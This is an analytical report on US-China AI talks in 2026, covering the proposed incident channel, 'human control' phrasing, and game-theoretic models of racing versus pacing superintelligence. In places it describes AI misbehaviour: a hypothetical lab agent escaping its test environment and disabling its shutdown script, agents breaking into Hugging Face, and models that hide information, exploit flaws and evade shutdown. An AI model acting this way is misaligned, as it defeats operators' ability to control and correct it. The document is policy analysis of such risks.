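At the White House in September, Xi asked both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. This is his favourite phrase about AI, but China's foreign ministry did not list human control among the eight things the leaders had agreed. So it was a Chinese position that Xi had put to Trump, who had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

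Foreign minister Wang Yi gave reporters more detail. In People's Daily's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says the presidents agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He says they also pointed out that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The White House list includes neither statement. Washington can easily accept the first, at least when the misuse is by terrorists, but the second would be hard to reconcile with American export controls on chips, which are meant to guard against China.

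Both governments' lists describe a relationship of strategic stability based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang said that fairness means rejecting zero-sum contests and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". The White House used the slogan without defining it. It had done something similar in May, when it adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability", as The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) points out. By Wang's definition, an American plan to keep a large and lasting lead in AI would be unfair. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead", presumably seeing no conflict with what Trump had agreed.

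### Has the dialogue met?

It has met at least once, though as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, four days before the leaders' talks, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. The Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In their lists from Washington, both governments then promised a "next exchange", which suggests that they counted New York as the first.

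It is less clear whether a second session took place. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that inaugural talks would take place in November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen that month. If so, the two governments kept their promise on 19 November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials by early December.

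Bessent and He led the New York talks, but neither list from Washington names anyone to lead the dialogue. The two men mainly negotiate tariffs, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If AI stays in the trade talks, a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could interrupt work on runaway agents. A negotiator might also exchange a safety measure for access to chips. But Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, and a panel of engineers could not. China's foreign ministry may want a separate arrangement, since Guo refers to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and doesn't mention trade.

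#### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has published a definition. After the September summit, Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

The best clues come from Bessent, who said, according to Yeni Şafak, that future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries are still establishing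 it.

Suppose an agent at a laboratory in Hangzhou leaves its test environment and spends an hour in an American university's network before the staff stop it. Beijing could report an accident, decide that an hour without lasting damage was too minor to report, or stay silent in case Washington called it a cyberattack. If the same agent disabled its shutdown script but never left the laboratory's machines, Americans would have no way to know. A warning about this second incident might be more useful to them, because their own laboratories could look for the same fault. It would also be harder to send, since it would reveal what a Chinese company's unreleased model could do.

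Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, which presents the same difficulty. Former US officials argue that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but also for Chinese security officials to tell them little. The two sides could fairly safely share a method for checking whether a model detects that it is being tested, but not the results for a particular model.

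#### Were superintelligence and pacing on the agenda?

Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had established "a new dialogue with China on SI". SI is the administration's new term for ordinary AI, so the talks could be about any AI system. Sputnik's editors added "[superintelligence]" after the abbreviation, which makes the quote look like proof that the governments discussed superintelligence.

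A summary of the Shenzhen meeting has the same problem. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but without defining it. The site aggregates financial news, and its summary doesn't quote him. If Trump said "super intelligence", he may have been talking about chatbots and drones. There is no solid public evidence that the two leaders have discussed machines that would far surpass people.

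The two sides may well have talked about losing control of AI. Xi raised human control of AI in Washington and Shenzhen, and Bessent named uncontrollable agents as a possible topic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were far from surpassing people in every field, so an official can worry about such agents without expecting superintelligence.

Neither government's published results include pacing AI development. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) expected the leaders to focus on the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors have priced AI companies on the expectation of rapid progress, so a real slowdown would probably cause the kind of losses Trump wanted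 to avoid. In the published accounts, Xi did not ask for a slowdown.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The rule did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's readout, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The White House had not published a readout when CNA's analysis appeared, so the American version comes from what Trump and Bessent told reporters on 20 November.

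China's version has one sentence on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report, also attributes the sentence to Xi alone. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan, but it concerns the whole relationship.

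Trump said he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). He added that "whoever wins SI wins". The reported remarks include no details of what the guardrails are, who will write them or when they will take effect. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent himself described the policy in similar terms, as both a race and a safety agreement.

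#### Bessent's military agreement

Only Bessent gave a specific result. In his CNBC interview, which Reuters covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
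- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

He seemed to treat these as the same commitment, but they would allow different things. Suppose an American general approves an attack on a hundred radar sites, and drones spend the next hour finding the radars and choosing which to hit. The attack satisfies the third version because the general launched it. It arguably breaks the first because the software makes a hundred decisions without anyone's involvement. It may or may not break the second, depending on whether "autonomous" describes the attack or each drone. A ship's missile defence, which may have only seconds to respond, could break the first version, but it probably wouldn't break the second or third because one interception isn't a major action.

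Both militaries could therefore accept the third version and keep most of their plans for autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had announced on 30 September plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd. Bessent's last sentence would not prevent that command from working as intended.

Xi probably did say something that Bessent could fairly summarise as he did. Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024, and a broad statement about people and military operations would have committed him to little more. The Chinese reports of the meeting don't mention military decisions, but that doesn't disprove Bessent's claim, because the readouts in May also left out an AI dialogue that the leaders had agreed to hold. A later case gives some reason to doubt the American account: in September the White House reported that Xi had accepted the term "super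 intelligence", yet China has gone on writing "AI". Without a text from either government, neither can hold the other to a particular version.

Bessent also said in the interview that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He overstated China's role, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI. If officials on either side expect AI attacks to come from the other country, they may use the incident channel mainly to make accusations.

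### China's proposals for everyone

China was proposing global rules on AI before it had a dialogue with Trump. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, the phrase Xi used in Washington and Shenzhen three years later. China first used the phrase internationally in this text, which was about AI in general and included requests for accurate data and explainable systems. Xi's use of the phrase in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of new alarm about superintelligence, but his decision to raise it in person with an American president twice in two months suggests that he now gives it some priority.

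The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. Its safety passage calls for risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. A channel between the two governments for AI incidents would serve the last two purposes. But most of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. It doesn't mention superintelligence or propose limits on training the most powerful models.

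China announced the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time. Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its base. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li describes the organisation as already founded and as a way to turn support for developing countries into an institution. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

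Countries that want cheap models and computing power have good reason to join, but few of them have a laboratory that could build a superintelligent system. Without the United States as a member, the organisation could not limit what OpenAI or Anthropic trains, though it could still help a ministry in Nairobi choose safe software.

Zhou Li's essay discusses extreme risk, describing experiments in which frontier models pursued the wrong goals, exploited flaws, hid information and tended to evade shutdown. It calls for a high degree of vigilance. It also lists "safe, reliable and controllable" AI as something the world agrees on, citing the EU's risk tiers, the UN's approach, China's policy and various countries' work on emergency off switches. These measures have little in common in practice. A European company can comply with rules on software that screens job applicants and still have no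 way to stop an agent that has copied itself to another country.

#### American objections

The Trump administration rejects regulation of AI by international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed centralised control and global governance of AI. He contrasted bureaucratic management with the independence of sovereign states. This objection is about who would make the rules, so a government could hold it and still take extreme risk seriously. Trump has other reasons too, since he has called fears about AI a hoax.

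The objection is strongest against a body hosted by one of the two main competitors. If the organisation wrote standards that suited Chinese models, American companies would lose customers and no one would be safer. The objection is weaker against sharing accident reports, because an escaped agent could reach computers in countries aligned with neither side.

Washington's approach is to deal with Beijing directly. Trump told reporters that no other country was close to the United States and China in AI. Guo called the new dialogue an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and repeated that the UN should have the central role. The two governments have agreed to meet, but Trump's remarks suggest a private arrangement between the strongest powers, while Guo presented the talks as a contribution to a system that Washington refuses to join.

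### How much the shared phrases commit anyone to

Each phrase that both sides have used, or could easily accept, has a cheap meaning and an expensive one.

| Phrase | Least it could require | Most it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person approves a major military operation | No company trains a system that people can't reliably stop |
| Joint guardrails | Officials compare their testing methods | Both countries enforce the same limits and inspect each other |
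| Preventing misuse | Police pursue terrorists and criminals who use AI | Neither country releases powerful models that anyone can download and modify |
| Warning of incidents | A call after damage has crossed the border | A prompt report of dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory |

Everything the governments have confirmed so far fits the middle column. They have promised to exchange views and set up a channel, and they share a concern about dangerous people getting hold of AI. None of this would stop a laboratory in either country from training its next model, or even delay it.

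The less demanding meanings still have some value. Two officials who have already compared notes on a minor accident will probably handle a serious one better than strangers would. A vague phrase can also become more precise, as "human control" did in 2024 when the two governments applied it to nuclear weapons. But a vague phrase could also mislead. If an American negotiator took Xi's words as consent to limits on self-improving AI, and Xi meant only that a person should always have the final say, each might wrongly think the other had broken a promise.

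Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A definition of an AI incident would be a modest result, but it would require each government to name at least one event it would have to report.

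## How the framing of superintelligence affects the case for cooperation

A common American argument against slowing AI development depends on a prediction about China. Thompson sets it out in four steps:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

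Experts disagree about the first step, which is a judgement about risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But if the first step is true, the conclusion seems incomplete, because an American system that escaped control would harm Americans whether or not China had slowed down. "Can't" in the second step must therefore mean "would lose too much", and that loss has to be weighed against the harm of losing control.

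The second step also leaves out the option of slowing down only partly. ChinaTalk puts the American lead at six or seven months, so the United States could give up some of it without falling behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, says that China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe does. Its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and he thinks this hasn't slowed Chinese companies much. His examples, though, are mostly rules on content, labelling and harm to users. They show that a country can regulate AI products and stay competitive, but a limit on training could hurt competitiveness much more.

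The evidence for the third step is mixed. Chinese officials and editors attacked Amodei's plan for pacing, but that plan didn't offer China an equal slowdown. Graylin points out that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's. He argues that a government desperate to reach AGI first would have bought them. The refusal is good evidence that Beijing values independence in chips above a few months of speed, although a government preparing for a long race might make the same choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence and warned that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But Alibaba's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese state would accept.

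People who say "China won't" are treating the chance of Chinese restraint as zero. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence, and the exact chance matters, as a small example shows.

### A two-player example

Suppose each country either paces or races. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
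| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that China paces. The United States can expect a payoff of 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Pacing is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than two-thirds. For example, racing has the higher expected payoff if *p* is 60% (2.6 against 2.4), but pacing does if *p* is 80% (3.2 against 2.8).

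Now suppose officials come to believe that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, and this belief raises the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5. Racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and pacing is worth 4*p*, so racing is better however likely China is to pace. Even if the Americans were certain of Chinese restraint, they would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. The Chinese would reason in the same way, so both countries would race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing.

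This second version is a true prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call the first a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a deer only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. If Sheehan is right to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, the two countries may be in a stag hunt, where cooperation is easier to achieve.

A country that believes superintelligence is a decisive prize sees different payoffs from racing and pacing, whereas its beliefs about a rival's intentions change only how likely it thinks the rival is to cooperate. A diplomat who convinced Washington that Xi was sincere could therefore bring about pacing in the first version of the game but not in the second.

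Fear of losing weakens the case for cooperation less than hope of winning does. If the lone pacer gets −4 instead of 0 in the first version, pacing is still the better choice for the United States when China is more than about 86% likely to pace too. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China took the lead is about the loser's fate, so by itself it raises how confident Americans must be that China will pace. It rules out pacing only if the winner would also gain more from dominating than from sharing a safe world.

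Fear of losing control has the opposite effect, because both countries would suffer. If the prize stays at 5 but each country loses 3 whenever either one races, a lone racer gets 2, two racers get −1 each, and a lone pacer gets −3. Pacing is then the better choice for the United States again if China is more than 50% likely to pace.

### Models of AI races

Researchers have built more careful versions of this game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

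(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here *A* is the payoff for being first, *B* the payoff for being second, *c* the shared cost, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still comes first against an accelerating one. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and caution against an accelerating rival cuts a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 20%. Accelerating then gains a country 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, before the shared cost. If the shared cost is above 2.4, mutual caution becomes stable. Mutual acceleration stays stable too, so the countries still have to find a way to move from acceleration to caution.

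The model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and that China may care more about spreading AI than about inventing it. If so, American officials could be trying to solve a dilemma that Beijing doesn't think it faces. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate over time and also finds that they could make cooperation possible.

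Roussel and colleagues' model depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries, with little uncertainty about the technology, each would keep to a mutual pause if it thought losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It would pause while the other raced only if it thought losing control would be nearly nine times as bad. Between those thresholds, the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to pause.

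The paper's case that a moratorium is becoming more realistic is weaker than its mathematics. It cites American polls, open letters, an order by President Biden and the British safety summit of 2023 as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control. Little of this shows what Chinese leaders think, but the model requires both governments to fear losing control. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

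*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, and a company can't bring about pacing by slowing down alone. If the risk is high, they won't race forever, because a company gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

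Fudenberg and Koh also let the companies hide new systems for a time before releasing them. In part of the range where pacing is possible, it then survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a large lead before the other notices. The model is about profits, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. States might find hiding even more tempting, because they can classify a project.

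*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, offers a rule of thumb for when an agreement becomes feasible. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. One commenter objected that leaders might value victory much more highly than these ratios assume, for example if they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

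Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the technology. This is a good reply to anyone who considers only the benefits of winning, but it does not prove that cooperation is the better choice. A more powerful technology increases both the benefits and the dangers, and the models' results depend on which grows more.

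### Four ways to describe superintelligence

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so leaders have to estimate these payoffs largely from descriptions of it. The table compares four descriptions that American and Chinese speakers use.

| Superintelligence as | Agreements this permits | Agreements this blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A race for supremacy | Measures that leave the ranking alone, such as keeping weapons from terrorists | Limits on training, and safety help that might speed up the rival |
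| A shared loss of control | Equal, inspected limits on AI that improves itself | Exemptions for secret or military projects |
| A threat to political security | Joint action against hackers and fraudsters | Foreign inspectors and exchanges of sensitive records |
| A matter of development rights | Wider access to models, and duties that fall first on the leader | Export controls, and a freeze at present levels |

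#### A race for supremacy

Officials who describe AI as a source of decisive advantage are in effect assigning a payoff of about 5 to a country that races while its rival does not. Rendall and colleagues add that this description could make war more likely. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might be quicker to fight in a crisis over Taiwan, where companies make many of the world's advanced chips. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even one aided by superintelligence. But a government could still start a war because it wrongly expected its rival to gain such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is unlikely while superintelligence is only a theory, but would become more likely if one country's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

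#### A shared loss of control

This description supports the strictest agreements because it reduces what anyone could gain from any kind of racing. It can also have the opposite effect. A scientist who tells a general that a machine will outthink every army on Earth makes both the danger and the prize sound larger. The general will want a treaty only if he also believes that nobody could control the machine and that it is coming soon. Many Chinese developers don't think it is coming soon.

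#### Political security

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay is the main Chinese example. His fear of cyberattacks overlaps with American fears, but his remedies hinder verification. His ministry would suspect an American inspector at a Hangzhou laboratory of spying. Cooperation is also difficult for Washington, because helping Beijing trace AI-generated "political rumours" could help it find dissidents.

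#### Development rights

People's Daily said that AI is not a "monopoly of great powers". ChinaTalk quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who fears a future like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI systems and everyone else has to use weak ones.

Someone who thinks in these terms could accept a limit on AI but would argue about where to set it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States might have 160 units of computing power to China's 10. A freeze would preserve that 16-to-1 ratio. A ceiling of 50 units for each country would force the United States to give up more than two-thirds of its computing power and allow China to increase its own fivefold. Each government could sincerely call its preferred formula an equal slowdown.

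### Research on race rhetoric

Scholars worried about describing AI development as a race well before the present dispute. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, cites a 2018 paper in which Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race carries risks even if there is no real race. People who believe they are racing have less reason to take precautions or talk to competitors.

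Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors later traced how American companies had used the story, and one of them wrote an account of the research for Transformer. American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

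This history shows that companies raised the China argument when it suited them, but it is weaker evidence that the argument changed policy. The Pentagon's AI budget request, for example, more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but it might have risen anyway as the technology improved. Some of the executives may also have believed what they said.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, similarly argues that in diplomacy governments all profess support for "responsible AI", but the idea of an arms race leads them to postpone or weaken specific limits. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but not on any published limit on what laboratories may train. Race talk evidently doesn't prevent every agreement, since Trump and Bessent kept talking about winning while they negotiated.

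People in China also read American rhetoric. ChinaTalk reports that comments on Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, and that some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist". It concludes that the Chinese researchers who know the American AI community best are starting to think that anti-Chinese ideology is the community's only motive. Comments on a popular post don't show what Chinese researchers in general think. But if the belief is spreading, Chinese engineers would think American restraint less likely, so a demand for Chinese concessions could make Chinese cooperation less likely.

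No published experiment appears to have tested whether how superintelligence is described affects officials' willingness to cooperate. The closest work is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from simulated AI races. The best results came when players recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over years and eventually signed agreements with strong verification. This suggests that a shared sense of danger helps, but it does not isolate the effect of the description. Researchers could test that by giving randomly chosen officials different descriptions of the same AI system and then asking them to negotiate.

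### How large a lead would be enough?

Some Americans accept that the country should slow down but want a bigger lead over China first. On a trip to Washington, Zilan Qian asked several of them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in a later essay that no lead will feel large enough, because Americans judge the gap by how threatening China seems and can always find another Chinese advantage to worry about.

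Qian tests these supposed advantages by asking whether a slowdown would give China time to turn them into better frontier models.

- **Talent.** A few well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace missing chips.
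- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also depends more and more on specialised training data, which Chinese companies still have to buy.

These answers are persuasive for a pause of about a year, but less so for a longer one, which would give China time to build more chip factories. Qian's view that the problem is mainly psychological is based partly on conversations. Even a calm official could want a safety margin, because China may have unreleased models and the estimate of six or seven months may be wrong. But that official should be able to say how big the margin has to be, because without a figure, "get ahead first" can justify any delay. The government could announce, for instance, that it would start pacing once an outside group had measured a lead of 12 months.

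A larger American lead may also make China less willing to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries behave alike, the country behind joins a mutual pause only if it thinks losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 1.6 times when the two are level, and it is higher for a country that is behind because that country has less to lose by gambling. Amodei wants a wide lead so that American companies can slow down, but under these assumptions the same lead would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

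### China's turn on climate

China's government has changed its mind about a global danger before, in the case of climate change. Chinese officials long treated foreign demands for emission cuts as a trap, according to *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026). In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent, and some regions regularly had rolling blackouts. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding commitments. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said rich countries should cut first, because the priority for poorer ones was development. Some influential commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.

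Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s, when 12 government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China. Their report, published in 2006, found that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. Beijing then made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan for 2011 to 2015, and public denial of climate change faded, perhaps partly because of censorship. Chan concludes that China would take the largest AI risks more seriously if its leaders saw them as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, even if they didn't believe superintelligence was close.

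The climate debate strongly resembles the one in September 2026, when Chinese editors said that Americans were using a real danger to hold China back and that the leading country should not set the terms. The frontier risk report linked to the internet regulator could be an early step towards a Chinese assessment like the one on climate.

The comparison with climate policy has serious limits. China could sell solar panels and electric cars and burn less imported oil while it cut emissions, but agreeing not to train a model would give it no comparable industry. Farmers and officials can also measure climate damage as it builds up, whereas the first clear proof of a permanent loss of control might come too late to be useful. And China produced its own climate assessment 18 years after the climate panel was founded, while Amodei fears a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. These objections least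 affect the lesson about domestic evidence, because Chinese leaders would probably still learn more from a runaway agent in a Chinese hospital network than from American essays.

### Interests, mistrust and verification

Sceptics reply that describing superintelligence differently would not change the rivalry. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) discusses what the two countries are competing over. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, mentions Chinese malware in American infrastructure, China's nuclear build-up and its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea. He also divides the AI race into five. Four are races to reach the frontier, to use AI across the economy, to supply it to other countries, and to adopt it in government and the military. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which he thinks both countries should avoid. An agreement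 on safety would leave them competing in the other four.

Describing superintelligence differently also does not remove mistrust. Abraham and colleagues find that a country will want to accelerate whenever it believes its rival will, even in the version of their game where both prefer caution. They conclude that the two governments need ways to share information and check each other's commitments. In discussing pacing, an editorial in World Journal likewise warns that one undetected violation could overturn the balance between the two countries.

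The sceptics are right that framing alone can't justify a large agreement. If American officials can't tell whether China is training a forbidden model, a speech by Xi about human control should not persuade them to stop their own companies. But national interests alone don't determine whether governments cooperate, because officials also have to judge how superintelligence would affect those interests. Two governments with the same quarrel over Taiwan could reach opposite decisions about pacing AI development if one expected a weapon it could control and the other expected an accident. The framing also affects how much inspection a government will accept, since it has more reason to let foreigners into its data centres if it expects a shared disaster than if it expects to win.

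### Subjects that need no shared view of superintelligence

The governments could act together on some dangers without agreeing on what AI will become. Thorbecke urges Beijing to work with other countries on the threats both sides can at least agree on, and Chan identifies cyberattacks as one.

Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States and China should warn each other when they find flaws in each other's banks or power grids, so that engineers can repair them before criminals break in. But intelligence agencies also use such flaws, and neither government is likely to report one it is exploiting. The two governments could start with flaws in software that both countries depend on.

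Cooperation against biological weapons is probably easier. Graylin says that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has only 93 million parameters and runs on a laptop, so neither government could keep all such tools away from terrorists. But a terrorist also has to make the virus, and Graylin says the machines for this come almost entirely from China and the United States. If manufacturers in both countries programmed the machines to reject dangerous sequences, this could stop an attack no matter what software was used to design it. Each country would be safer even if its officials thought superintelligence was a fantasy. World Journal calls a ban on AI-made biological and chemical weapons the field's broadest point of consensus, and says a tacit understanding could work without a signed agreement.

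The editorial also proposes that the governments notify each other of serious model failures, unauthorised actions on networks and misuse by non-state groups. Graylin wants a hotline that both sides will answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other.

These measures could change the odds in the two-player example without slowing any frontier laboratory. Suppose American officials think China is 50% likely to keep to a pacing agreement. If China then reported several accidents promptly, including one that embarrassed a leading company, the officials might reasonably raise their estimate above two-thirds. A record of concealment would lower it. The officials would have this evidence before they had to decide whether to slow down.
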